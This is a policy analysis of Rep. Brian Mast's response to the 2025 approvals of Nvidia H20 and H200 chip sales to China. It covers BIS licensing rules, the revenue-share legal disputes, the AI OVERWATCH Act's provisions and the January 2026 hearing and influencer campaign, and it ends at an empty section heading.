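# Brian Mast's response to the Trump administration's approvals of Nvidia chip sales to China

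## The H20 and H200 approvals of 2025 and Mast's first response

In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration twice agreed to let Nvidia, the leading American designer of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, sell China processors that US export controls had kept out. In July it dropped a restriction it had imposed three months earlier on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits. In December it approved the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind the Blackwell line, which the administration still barred from China. Trump wanted the US government to receive 15% of the proceeds from the H20 and 25% from the H200.

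Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. One of its subcommittees has jurisdiction over the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that grants or denies export licenses, so Mast has more say than most Republicans over any bill to change how BIS treats AI chips. In December 2025 he explained the approval of H200 sales to China as part of a strategy to keep the United States ahead. On December 19 he introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress notice of such sales and time to block them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The sales were still in dispute a year later, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to face senators' questions about them, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put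 commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

### Why AI chips need a license

Developers use these chips to train AI models on large amounts of data and then to run the finished models (inference). China has capable chip designers but cannot manufacture advanced chips in the numbers its AI companies want. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who calls this shortage "the central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. The chips also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers such "dual-use" goods and is meant to restrict exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential.

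A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer applies to BIS for an export license, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The decision depends largely on the review policy BIS has already set for that type of chip and destination. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS refuses by default, and some lawyers describe the policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application. An administration can therefore open or close the Chinese market without a new law by changing the review policy or telling a company that a chip now needs a license.

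### The H20 reversal and the 15% share

The administration took that second route in April 2025, when it told Nvidia and other chip firms that they needed licenses to ship certain chips, including the H20, to China. Officials said the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future." About three months later, on July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" in that spring's trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. When members of Congress had asked him in June whether the administration planned to ease chip controls, he said it had "done just the opposite" and cited the H20 as his example.

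Officials also defended the sale on its merits. Bessent suggested that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, in which case a ban would only make Nvidia lose customers. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip" and said the policy of withholding state-of-the-art chips had not changed.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected publicly in a July 18 letter to Lutnick, which appears in the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese firms can buy at home in quantity, not with other American chips. By that measure he put the H20 far ahead, above all in the high-bandwidth memory that inference needs. He pointed to evidence that the Chinese company Tencent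 had trained large models on H20 clusters big enough to count as supercomputers under US law, the risk the government had cited in April. He proposed a limit rather than a total ban, set just above the best chips China makes for itself and rising as those improved.

Reuters' *Top Republican on China panel objects to resumption of Nvidia H20 chip* (2025) described the letter as an unusual case of a Republican publicly disagreeing with Trump's policy. Democrats risked less by objecting. On July 28, the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025) announced that Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, had co-signed a letter condemning the use of chip controls as leverage in trade talks.

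Searches found no statement by Mast on the reversal. He may well have made one that was not widely recorded, so the lack of results is weak evidence of what he thought.

On August 11 Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the H20 revenue from China and had settled for 15%. AMD agreed to the same share on a comparable chip. Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the press, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The arrangement was still vague at the end of the month. Nvidia's finance chief said the government had voiced an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*. Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the previous quarter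 and left them out of its forecast for the next.

Moolenaar objected again, questioning the deal's legal basis and warning that a government that earns money from licenses has a reason to grant them. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied in Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025) that the administration could raise revenue in "novel ways" while protecting national security. Semafor also counted Nebraska Republican Don Bacon among the critics. Searches found no statement by Mast on the 15% share either.

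His comments on BIS are easier to find from periods when the office was tightening controls. BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that face special export restrictions, which a listed company could avoid by buying through a subsidiary. On September 30 Mast praised a new rule that extended the restrictions to businesses at least half owned by listed companies. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration’s Closure of BIS Loophole* (2025), he called the contest over technology "must-win" and said that his committee was working to write "President Trump's decisive action" into law. Moolenaar, whose public record on the chip sales differs from Mast's, praised the rule in the same release.

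### The H200 approval and the January rule

Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8 in a social media post. He said that Nvidia could sell the chip to "approved customers" in China, that the United States would receive 25%, and that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively" (quoted in DW). Within about a week, Moolenaar, the administration's most persistent Republican critic on chips, wrote to Lutnick to request a briefing by January 15. He framed his objection as a defense of Trump's earlier record, warning that the sale risked undercutting the advantage "that President Trump achieved in his first term" (quoted in Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*).

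BIS carried out the decision with a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must stay below two ceilings. Its total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules, must be under 21,000, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with memory, under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Blackwell chips remain out of reach. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

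- **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use at home, measured in total processing performance. The count starts with the chip's first US sales, so H200s sold in earlier years enlarge the allowance.
- **Supply.** The exports may not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment on US soil, though it may test a sample from each batch.
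- **Customer checks.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use. The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred users cannot simply rent the chips over the internet, and BIS must receive a list of planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The presumption of denial still covers Chinese companies' data centers abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that a Chinese company that wants to build in Malaysia, for example, "cannot buy H200s to do that," according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*.

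According to Khawam, Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips, which leaves Washington some leverage, is better than pushing China to build its own. In this view, strict controls had backfired by handing market share to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon and taking revenue from American ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the official version in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that sales "under controlled conditions" would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

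Sacks's argument depends on Nvidia chips mostly replacing Chinese chips in China, but the supply figures suggest they would add to them instead. Khawam puts the 50% cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. If Chinese firms can use every chip they can get, imports on that scale add to the total supply and Huawei still sells all it makes.

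Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and it hesitated again over the H200. An official of China's semiconductor association said in January that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better." If Beijing means to protect its own chipmakers whatever Washington sells, China will not become very dependent on Nvidia, which weakens Sacks's argument. Stalled orders also postpone the danger his critics fear.

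Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also doubted the safeguards. They saw "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. At a hearing on January 14, Mast warned that China would "likely overtake us" if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" there, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

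### The legal dispute over the two payments

Two provisions of US law restrict charging for export licenses. Under the Export Control Reform Act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported ..." Fifteen House Democrats cited both provisions against the 15% share in a letter to Trump that the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) published on September 11.

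The 15% share was barely formalized. Trump agreed to it in a meeting, no regulation set it out, and a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not require payment. This informality offers a weak legal defense, because a side deal is arguably not a charge for processing an application. But Trump, describing his talks with Huang, said he had wanted a payment "because I'm giving you a release," which seriously weakens that defense. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Joe Biden, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payment is treated as a side deal.

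Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute said in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) that a share of sales revenue is an ordinary tax and that "export taxes are unconstitutional." But the constitutional ban may not cover the H20, which is made in Taiwan and can be shipped to China without entering the United States. *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that both payments are illegal but concedes that some cases limit the ban to goods shipped from the United States, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

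The administration created a proper legal basis for the 25% share through a tariff. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, which puts a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. It rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Nvidia must bring China-bound H200s from Taiwan to the United States for the testing that the BIS rule requires. Customs collects the tariff when the chips arrive, before they go on to China. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim on goods they re-export.

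The charge is formally an import duty, not a license fee or an export tax. But it exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, consumer products, industry and public agencies, and the commerce secretary may exempt more. That leaves few chips subject to the tariff except those headed abroad, and the Congressional Research Service notes that critics could therefore describe the scheme as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs." The phrase "in connection with" in the bar on license fees may also cover a charge that the government collects under a different statute in order to sell licenses. As of March 2026, the Service knew of no court decision interpreting the bar.

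H200s bound for China now pass through the United States, so the government can no longer argue that they don't leave from American soil. Dong thinks this makes the Export Clause argument stronger against the 25% share than against the 15% share. The clause allows user fees that match the cost of a government service, but a charge set as a percentage of a chip's value does not look like a user fee.

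Defenders can reply that the tariff might catch some chips meant for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. They can also point out that courts have tended to defer to presidents on Section 232. The Congressional Research Service leaves all three questions open. The Section 232 objection looks the hardest to answer, because a tariff that exempts nearly all chips for domestic use does little to adjust imports.

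It is less clear who would bring a case. If Nvidia sued and won, it could lose its licenses as a result. Two of its shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they sought company records and did not challenge the arrangement itself. Dong argues that rival chipmakers, cloud providers and customers facing higher prices could all sue. The Congressional Research Service observes that if nobody with the right to sue does so, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the president has this power. In the House, Mast's committee handles that response. Searches found no statement by Mast on either the 15% share or the 25% payment.

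### Mast's December interview

Mast gave his first account of the H200 decision in an interview with Fox News, before the rule and the tariff existed. The article dates from December 2025, after Trump's announcement on the 8th. Its exact date is uncertain, but Mast probably spoke before he introduced a bill on the 19th, because the article does not mention it.

Asked for the White House's reasoning, Mast answered with one word, "Dominate." He said he had learned of the plan in a one-on-one conversation with Kessler and could not share the details. He did say there was "a very specific strategy being executed" to preserve American dominance, raise market share and widen the lead in everything related to AI, from chips to cloud computing. Because the question was about the administration's thinking, his one-word answer described its aim as much as his own view. But Fox News also described him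 as expressing renewed confidence in the White House's leadership, and he raised no objection to the sale.

He added an argument that seems to be his own. As chairman he also deals with foreign arms sales, which he called "a very encumbered process." The main complaint he hears from allies is that they have paid for equipment and then waited years for it, in some cases ten. He did not want rules written for "one adversary" to leave American industry so "bogged down" that it could no longer compete.

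Other lawmakers in the article were less comfortable. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, worried that the technology could fall into the wrong hands, and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he did not understand the logic. Mast acknowledged that "people naturally have questions." He had asked the administration to brief more members, starting with subcommittee leaders, and said Kessler had agreed, though Mast gave no date. That month, Moolenaar also asked Kessler's department for a briefing, in a letter that criticized the sale.

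The bill that Mast introduced on December 19 would put AI chips through a congressional review modeled on the one for arms sales.

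## What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast said the bill would let Congress oversee AI chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales." The bill's official text is dated December 18, 2025, but Mast's committee announced it on the 19th, the date used in news reports. All six original cosponsors were Republicans, including Moolenaar.

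The version he introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had a single class of "covered" chips. The Commerce Department could license these chips for China only after notifying Congress and waiting 30 days. The bill did not permanently ban any chip. A Blackwell sale would have gone through the same review as an H200 sale, and Commerce could have approved it if Congress failed to block it.

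On January 21, 2026, the committee adopted a substitute text, which Mast said drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The substitute mainly added a class of "restricted" chips, including Blackwell, for which Commerce would have to deny every license. Democrats on the committee supported the bill after that change, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). The substitute also lengthened the congressional review in summer and kept the bill's technical thresholds fixed for longer.

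Two later proposals kept this two-class design. On April 30, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. In June, Mast offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add his version to the annual defense bill.

### Which chips the bill reaches

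The June text covers a chip if its total processing performance is at least 4,800 or its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. Slower chips can also qualify based on their performance density, roughly total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a total processing performance of 2,400 is covered at a density of 1.6, and one with 1,600 is covered at a density of 3.2. Chips with very fast links to other chips are also covered. The bill excludes products not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming hardware.

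The bill would classify a covered chip as a restricted chip if its total processing performance is at least 21,000, or if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The 21,000 limit matches the ceiling in the January 2026 BIS rule, so the bill would write the administration's own cutoff for Blackwell into law.

A chip's total processing performance is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 2,368. The H200 performs about 990 trillion, which gives roughly 15,800. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* puts the H100, which has the same processor as the H200 but slower memory, at about 16,000, and the B300, a Blackwell chip, at 60,000. The last row of the table is a hypothetical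 chip, weaker than the H200 but new to the market.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Status under the June text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | about 2.9 | about 4,000 | Covered |
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 19 | about 4,800 | Covered |
| B300 (Blackwell) | about 60,000 | over 30 | about 8,000 | Restricted |
| Invented chip, first marketed in 2027 | 5,000 | 6 | 2,000 | Restricted |

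The H20 narrowly misses the thresholds in every test of computing power. Its score is just under 2,400, and its density is just under the 3.2 that would cover a chip of its speed. It is covered only because its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit. Khawam wrote that the bandwidth test "may" capture the H20, and on these figures it almost certainly does. The H200 easily qualifies as a covered chip but is below both limits for restricted chips, though only slightly below the density limit. The B300 has almost three times the processing power allowed before a chip is restricted.

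Commerce would have to refuse to license the hypothetical chip but could still license the H200, which has more than three times its processing performance. This is because a chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, is restricted if it meets any one of the covered tests for processing performance or density. The rule is meant to keep Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limits. It would also mean that the H200 remained about the best American chip a Chinese company could buy while Nvidia's other customers moved to newer ones.

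However, the rule for new chips leaves out memory bandwidth. If Nvidia released a successor with the H20's modest processing performance and even faster memory, it would be a covered chip, but Commerce could still license it after review. Such a chip could be quite useful in China for inference.

The January substitute very probably had the same thresholds. The December and June texts set identical limits for covered chips, and the April Senate bill has the June figures for both classes. Khawam's description of the January version also puts the H200 and Blackwell on opposite sides of the ban and gives the same cutoff date for new products.

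### From application to license

The bill would require a license for any export of a covered chip to a "country of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The December version also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The June text instead lets the secretary of state add countries from an existing list of arms-embargoed destinations. The requirement depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its location, so it would also apply to Chinese companies' data centers abroad. It would not apply when a Chinese company rents computing power over the internet from a data center owned by another company, because no chip is transferred. BIS could not satisfy the requirement with a general license covering many sales.

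Before approving a license, BIS would send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The committees would learn the type and number of chips, the final user and every license condition. They would also receive four certifications, with the analysis behind each.

The first concerns the buyer. BIS must certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly, and will not do so. It must also certify that the US government has no information suggesting otherwise. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's security services, and BIS would have to explain how the license conditions deal with that. Taken literally, the requirement is close to impossible to meet for some likely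 customers. Khawam notes, for example, that the Defense Department identifies Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company."

BIS must also certify that the sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips to American users, or US national security in general. Finally, it must certify that the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. On a strict reading, almost any large sale to China fails that last test, because it adds to China's total. An administration that accepts Sacks's argument could answer that the American chips would only replace Chinese ones, but it would have to put that analysis in writing.

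These conditions are demanding only if officials apply them strictly. The bill assigns no outside body to check certifications and sets no penalty for weak ones. If BIS certified a doubtful sale, Congress's remedy would be to block the sale.

The committees would have 30 days to consider each proposal, or 60 if it arrived between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is usually away much of the time. During that period Congress could enact a joint resolution prohibiting the sale. The resolution could specify only the chips and the buyer, so Congress could not use it to rewrite the license conditions. Because of a drafting slip, the June text extends the summer waiting period to 60 days but still counts only resolutions enacted within 30. This may not matter much in practice, since a resolution enacted later would still be a law against the sale.

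A more important difference between the versions is how a resolution would reach a vote. The December bill borrowed fast-track procedures from the arms-sales law, under which senators can force a resolution out of committee and limit debate on it. It also would have given a resolution that had cleared committee priority on the House floor. The June text drops both provisions, so party leaders could let the waiting period run out without scheduling a vote. The Senate bill keeps the notice and the 30-day wait but leaves out the joint resolution, so senators who objected to a sale would have to pass an ordinary law against it.

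### The reset of existing licenses

The bill would end every existing license to ship covered chips to a country of concern as soon as it became law, including licenses for the H20 and H200. Until 14 days after the commerce secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," BIS would have to reject each new application within one business day.

The strategy would have to set out how the United States can win the AI race and what China gains from American chips. It would also have to determine whether China would stop or reduce its own chip production if its companies could buy American designs, which bears directly on Sacks's case for the sales. Finally, it would have to estimate what China could do with AI using only chips it made itself.

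The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, and the administration would write it, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could submit one quickly. Even then, a company whose application BIS had rejected during the freeze would have to apply again, and Congress would still have its 30-day review. BIS could issue an H200 license no sooner than about 44 days after the strategy was submitted, and later if its own review took time.

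Delay would also prolong the ban on restricted chips, which has no expiry date in the text. Members of Congress call it a two-year ban, referring to the 24 months after the strategy arrives during which BIS may not change the thresholds. After that, BIS could raise the thresholds and so allow Blackwell sales if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and BIS found no harm to national security. It would have to consult Congress but would not need its consent. A version prepared for the Senate's defense bill shortened the period to 18 months, according to a July newsletter posted by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026).

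If an administration never wrote a strategy, both the H200 freeze and the Blackwell ban would stay in place indefinitely. The Trump administration wants H200 sales, so it has a strong reason to write one, but a future administration opposed to all chip sales could choose not to.

### Easier exports to allies

The bill would also loosen some controls. An American company that BIS designated as a "trusted United States person" could ship covered chips to its own data centers in most countries without certain licenses it now needs. Khawam says companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle might qualify. The company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The June text added a requirement to check customers' identities and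 excluded every country on the arms-embargo list, while the December version excluded only the named adversaries.

The licensing exemption for American-owned data centers addresses Mast's complaint, made in his December interview, about slow deliveries to allies. Allies' own companies would still need licenses, and BIS would only have to "consider options" for extending the exemption to allied countries.

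### The arms-sales model and the veto

Mast modeled the review on the Arms Export Control Act. Since 1976 the executive branch has had to notify Congress before major arms sales, and Congress can stop a sale by joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. Congress would probably also fail to block H200 sales that the president had personally announced.

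The arms-sales process still gives Congress some influence, mostly before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, often 20 to 40 days ahead. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally holds off while they negotiate. The executive can ignore this custom, as the Trump administration did in February 2025 when it went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not create a similar informal stage, and Khawam doubts that one would develop, since the bill exists to constrain an administration that disagrees with it.

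Notice would still have some value, because the administration would have to name each Chinese buyer to Congress and defend the sale in writing, which would make a bad sale politically riskier. But the provisions that need no later vote would do more to stop sales. Congress would have to override a veto only once, to pass the bill itself, or could attach it to a law the president was willing to sign. After that, the ban on restricted chips, the end of existing licenses and the freeze would all operate automatically. In practice, the bill would impose a firm ban on Blackwell and most new chips, but only a delay and a much weaker check on the H200.

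### Objections to the bill

Sacks endorsed a social media post that said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. This is fair for the restricted class of chips. The president could not offer Blackwell chips in a trade negotiation, and unlike the arms-sales law, the bill has no emergency waiver. He would lose much less control over the H200, because his administration would still make the decision and he could veto a congressional attempt to reverse it.

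The objection that Congress lacks the authority to take this power is weak. The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce, and the president controls dual-use exports because Congress delegated that power to him by statute. Khawam points to a precedent from the late 1990s, when Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the stricter State Department regime over concerns about technology reaching China. A resolution that goes to the president for signature also avoids the defect the Supreme Court found in 1983, when it struck down provisions that let Congress overrule the executive without sending the measure to the president.

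Khawam makes a better argument against the ban, on policy grounds. He would rather put even the most powerful chips through notice and review, because a statutory ban tends to outlast the reasons for it. He concedes that review works only if the executive treats it as legitimate. The power to adjust the thresholds after 24 months also partly addresses his concern.

The bill would let Congress prohibit chip sales to China by joint resolution, but only BIS could license them. Several conservative influencers wrongly claimed that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" sales. A Democratic majority that favored exports could only decline to block sales that the administration had already proposed.

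Darrell Issa, a California Republican on the committee, worried that the bill "begins to put us into the position of being a regulator," and said Congress is not a good one. His concern about the workload is reasonable, because BIS would have to send over every sale separately, with its supporting analysis, and two committees would have a month to judge each one. But a license could go ahead without any action by Congress, and a resolution could only stop a sale, not change its terms. Issa also wanted the review moved to the start of the application process so that it would not hold up chip production. This would save time, but the committees would review a sale before BIS had settled the conditions meant to make it safe.

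Meeks, by contrast, wished the bill "directly prohibited the sale of H200s," Roll Call reported, though he supported it for delaying those sales and allowing review. His own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025), would have banned them. It was introduced the same day as Mast's. The committee also rejected, along party lines, an amendment from Rhode Island Democrat Gabe Amo stating that H200 sales to China endanger national security. Mast said the amendment disregarded the bill's security conditions.

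On this point the bill's text supports Meeks. If an administration is willing to sign the certifications, H200 sales can resume within a couple of months of the strategy. The bill does not limit volume, and the quantities could be large. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish advocacy group, cites an estimate by former US official Chris McGuire that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) said the bill "codifies important national security requirements" from the BIS rule, but the June text omits that rule's 50% cap and its requirement for laboratory testing in the United States, so BIS could relax both without asking Congress.

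### The revenue shares

The December bill, the Senate companion and the June text do not mention the government's 15% or 25% share of chip sales. The closest provision requires showing the two committees "any and all license conditions," which would reveal a payment written into a license but probably not the informal 15% arrangement on the H20. The bill also would not change the tariff behind the 25% share or the existing ban on license fees. If Congress passed the bill, the government would lose its share of any sale the bill stopped but could keep collecting it on the rest.

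## How Mast opposed the sales without attacking Trump

### The January 14 hearing

On January 14, 2026, the day after BIS released its H200 rule, Mast's committee held a hearing on how to win the "AI arms race" against China. In his opening remarks, he argued against letting China buy advanced chips freely, but he did not mention that Trump had just allowed sales of such chips. He warned that China could overtake the United States with Nvidia's chips, and called this warning "the highest of compliments" to the company. He said Chinese factories could not close the gap themselves because they were lucky to get 30 working chips out of every 100. Since AI helps build better AI, he expected whichever country was ahead to pull further ahead.

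Mast mentioned Trump once, to credit him, saying that "our lead grew" after Trump blocked exports of the most advanced chipmaking tools to China in 2019. The transcript in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) contains no reference to the H200, the new rule or the December decision. The word "freely" in his warning also helped Mast avoid criticizing Trump directly. BIS had attached conditions to the sales, so a listener could take the warning as support for those conditions or as an argument against selling the chips at all.

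When Democrats on the committee criticized the rule, Mast pointed several times to its safeguards, Nextgov reported. He said that BIS would approve no chips for a military end user and that the rule had "very specific controls" on remote access. He called the customer checks "significant," according to *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by Air Freight News. Other Republicans were also careful. Michael McCaul of Texas said, without mentioning the H200, that China steals a great deal of American intellectual property "but we don't have to sell it to them." Bill Huizenga of Michigan said he appreciated the rule but would watch how strictly BIS enforced it.

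Mast's praise for the safeguards is hard to reconcile with his opening remarks, which described DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as contractors for the Chinese military. If BIS accepted that description, its condition on military users would exclude some of the most likely buyers. Mast may have been trying to hold the administration to a strict reading of its own rule. But Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the condition on military users would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce." Jon Finer, who held the same post under Biden, pointed out that the rule relied on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their customers.

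Unlike Mast, Pottinger also criticized the decision itself. In his testimony in FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he called it "disastrous" and asked Congress to reverse it. But he too was gentle with Trump. He said the president wanted to win the AI race but "may not be aware" of how much the sale would damage that goal. He blamed "faulty arguments" that others had put to the administration. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, opened his testimony with a passage on denying computing power to adversaries, then said he had copied it from the Trump administration. He blamed business executives for the change in policy.

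The Democrats blamed Trump by name. Meeks said the president was "desperate to resolve the trade war he started" and had made concessions to China to get a deal, according to The Star. Gabe Amo accused Trump of "sabotaging our national security" by selling technology to the highest bidder, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China*. Two days earlier, they had also attacked the 25% payment in a letter to Lutnick, which Amo's office included in *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

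### Sacks, Loomer and the influencer posts

Mast's bill had drawn little public attention since December. On January 15, about a dozen conservative accounts on X began attacking it, mostly arguing that it would take power from Trump and give it to Congress. Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist with 1.8 million followers, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and wrote "Kill the bill," Axios reported.

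Sacks joined in that night by sharing a post from an account called Wall Street Mav with the comment "Correct." The post argued that the bill would handicap Trump and claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating it, although Mast and all the bill's cosponsors were Republicans. Sacks may have meant to endorse only the argument about presidential power.

The posts were suspiciously alike. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, an investigation connected with a watchdog group called the Midas Project, counted seven accounts that said the bill would strip Trump of power or control. Four invoked his authority as "Commander in Chief," and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners." Two also wrote "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, an error people rarely make when typing but can easily miss when pasting.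 The typo is good evidence that at least those two accounts drew on a shared text, and the repeated phrases suggest that others did too.

It remained unclear whether anyone had paid for the posts and, if so, who. Several of the accounts had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post without disclosing the payment. Tyler Johnston later reported in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that one of the people who had attacked the bill was a recruiter for the firm. Johnston conceded that this was "not a smoking gun," since the same influencers may work with several firms or join a campaign unpaid.

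Nvidia had an obvious motive, since the bill threatened its sales to China. Nvidia and Influenceable didn't answer Model Republic's request for comment, but Model Republic sent it on a Friday night, so their silence means little. Loomer has denied taking money for her posts. Activists may also have shared talking points with each other without being paid.

Nvidia openly opposed the bill. Huang said in early January that export control belonged with the Commerce Department and that one enforcer in the government was "plenty." After the posts, company spokesman John Rizzo told Axios that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" that are on US restriction lists. An unnamed White House ally said Mast seemed to be positioning himself as "Huawei's Employee of the Month."

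Mast criticized Huang, Nvidia and pro-Trump influencers, but not Trump. He told Axios that his job was "not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang, and that he would give the president "the most sound advice that I can." On January 17 he accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies. In another post, which the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced, he told "every so-called MAGA influencer being paid to push this garbage" to be embarrassed. He called Nvidia a "woke DEI company" and said it funded a Democratic congresswoman. His critics had accused him of helping Democrats, and he was making the same charge against Nvidia. He also stated as fact that his opponents were being paid, which went beyond the evidence.

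His reply to Sacks was more restrained. He presented the bill as continuing Trump's existing limits on the most advanced chips. According to Roll Call, Mast wrote that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China if he wanted, but "I advise the opposite." This was his plainest statement against the H200 sales in these months, but he still wrote as if Trump were deciding whose advice to take. Trump had announced the sales more than five weeks earlier, and BIS had already written the rule.

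### The committee vote and the Amo amendment

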